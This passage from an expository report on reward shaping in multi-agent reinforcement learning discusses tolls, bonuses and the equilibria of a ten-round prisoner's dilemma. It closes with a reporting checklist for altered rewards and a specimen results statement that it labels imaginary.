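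A designer can avoid claims about preferences by treating the change to the rewards as a policy intervention. Garrido-Merchán lists a Pigouvian toll, a charge for the harm an action does to others, as a form of reward shaping that deliberately changes the equilibria. In the game used throughout this report, defecting costs the other player 4. A toll of 4 on each defection makes cooperation dominant and collects nothing once both players cooperate.

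Outside simulation, someone has to pay for a bonus. Paying both agents 3 for every cooperative move costs 60 over ten rounds, while their combined score rises by 40. Paying each agent 3 only for mutual cooperation in round ten costs 6, provided the agents find the cooperative equilibrium. A fine of 3 for each defection creates the same incentives as a bonus of 3 for each cooperative move, because the two differ only by a constant, but the fine costs the payer nothing if everyone cooperates.

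Someone also has to observe the moves. If an inspector notices only a fraction q of defections, the expected toll is 4q, which exceeds the gain from defecting only when q is above one half. Agents might also hide their moves or refuse to take part, as Chelărescu's agents could. The best reply to doubts about realism is to include these costs and errors in the training game. The results are then evidence about the toll as a policy, and a separate run under the original rewards shows what happens without the toll.

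### A change to the problem

In a single round of the running game, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium if each agent receives the sum of both rewards. Garrido-Merchán accepts that such a change may be the right engineering decision, but argues that it "must be reported as a change to the problem", not as a faster way to solve it. Under this rule, every bonus, prosocial weight or guilt term that makes the agents cooperate in the ten-round running game must be reported the same way.

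The rule is sound, but reporting the formula alone isn't enough. One of Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas has payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0. If each agent receives the sum of both payoffs, each gets 6 from mutual cooperation and 7 when only one defects, so in the pure equilibria one player exploits the other. A reader told only that the agents shared their rewards would expect them to cooperate. The designer should also report the equilibria of the training game. Even if shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged, the designer should report it, because it can affect which one the agents reach.

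### Has the designer built in the result?

A designer who makes cooperation dominant by rewarding it, and then observes cooperation, can fairly be criticized for building in the result. With a bonus of 3 for each cooperative move, the designer can predict cooperation by simple arithmetic before training starts, so the experiment only confirms that the learner works.

The criticism is weaker when the training game doesn't determine the outcome. With a guilt coefficient of 0.5 in the Fehr–Schmidt formula, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of a round, so the designer can't know in advance which one the agents will reach. Garcia Segura and colleagues stated openly that they raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation, and they suggest reading the change as an internal reward for reaching the best joint outcome. This change partly built in the shaper's cooperation,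 but the partner's cooperation was a finding because the partner kept the original payoffs.

Before training begins, the designer can write down the equilibria of the training game. Any behaviour that these equilibria guarantee is not a discovery. It may still be worth reporting whether the agents retaliate, how often they reach each equilibrium and how small a bonus they need.

### A reporting checklist

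Details that look minor can decide the outcome. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a pie. The one who makes the first offer gets 67% at a discount factor of 0.5 and 53% at 0.9, and he remarks that a negotiation result without the protocol and discount factor "reports almost nothing". For altered rewards, a report should:

- give the original payoffs, the number of rounds or the stopping rule, and the discount factor;
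- say what the agents observe, including the round number, earlier moves and any information about the length;
- give the formula, size and schedule of the alteration, and say which agents receive it;
- for shaping, give the potential at the end of an episode and the discount factor in the formula;
- list the known equilibria of both games and say which results they already guarantee;
- name the reason for the alteration and the evidence for it;
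- compare the agents with others that trained on the original rewards for the same time, and give the number of runs;
- give each agent's score under the original payoffs, its cooperation rate by round and its results against fixed partners;
- describe what happened when training continued without the alteration;
- include every size of alteration that the designer tried, even the ones that failed; and
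- state which conclusions about the original game the results do not support.

### A specimen statement

The statement below uses the running game, but its results are imaginary.

> The original game is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and -2. Both agents see the round number and all earlier moves, and they do not discount future rewards. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is defection in every round. In the training game, each agent receives an extra 5 if both cooperate in round ten. This makes cooperation in all ten rounds an equilibrium outcome, but constant defection is still an equilibrium. The extra reward represents a payment from an outside party who can observe the last round. It costs that party 10 per game if both agents cooperate in round ten, and cooperation in all ten rounds raises the agents' combined original score by 40 compared with constant defection.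 With the payment, 13 of 20 pairs learned to cooperate in every round and 7 learned to defect in every round. Without it, all 20 pairs learned to defect. The cooperating agents scored 20 each under the original payoffs. When one agent was forced to defect in round nine, its partner defected in round ten in 11 of the 13 cooperating pairs. The other two pairs had not reached an equilibrium, because an agent could have gained by defecting in round nine. When training continued without the payment, all 13 pairs returned to defection, starting in round ten. Separate runs with payments of 3 and 4 produced no cooperation. These learners can find cooperation when a last-round payment of 5 makes it an equilibrium, but the results are not evidence that self-interested agents cooperate in the original game.
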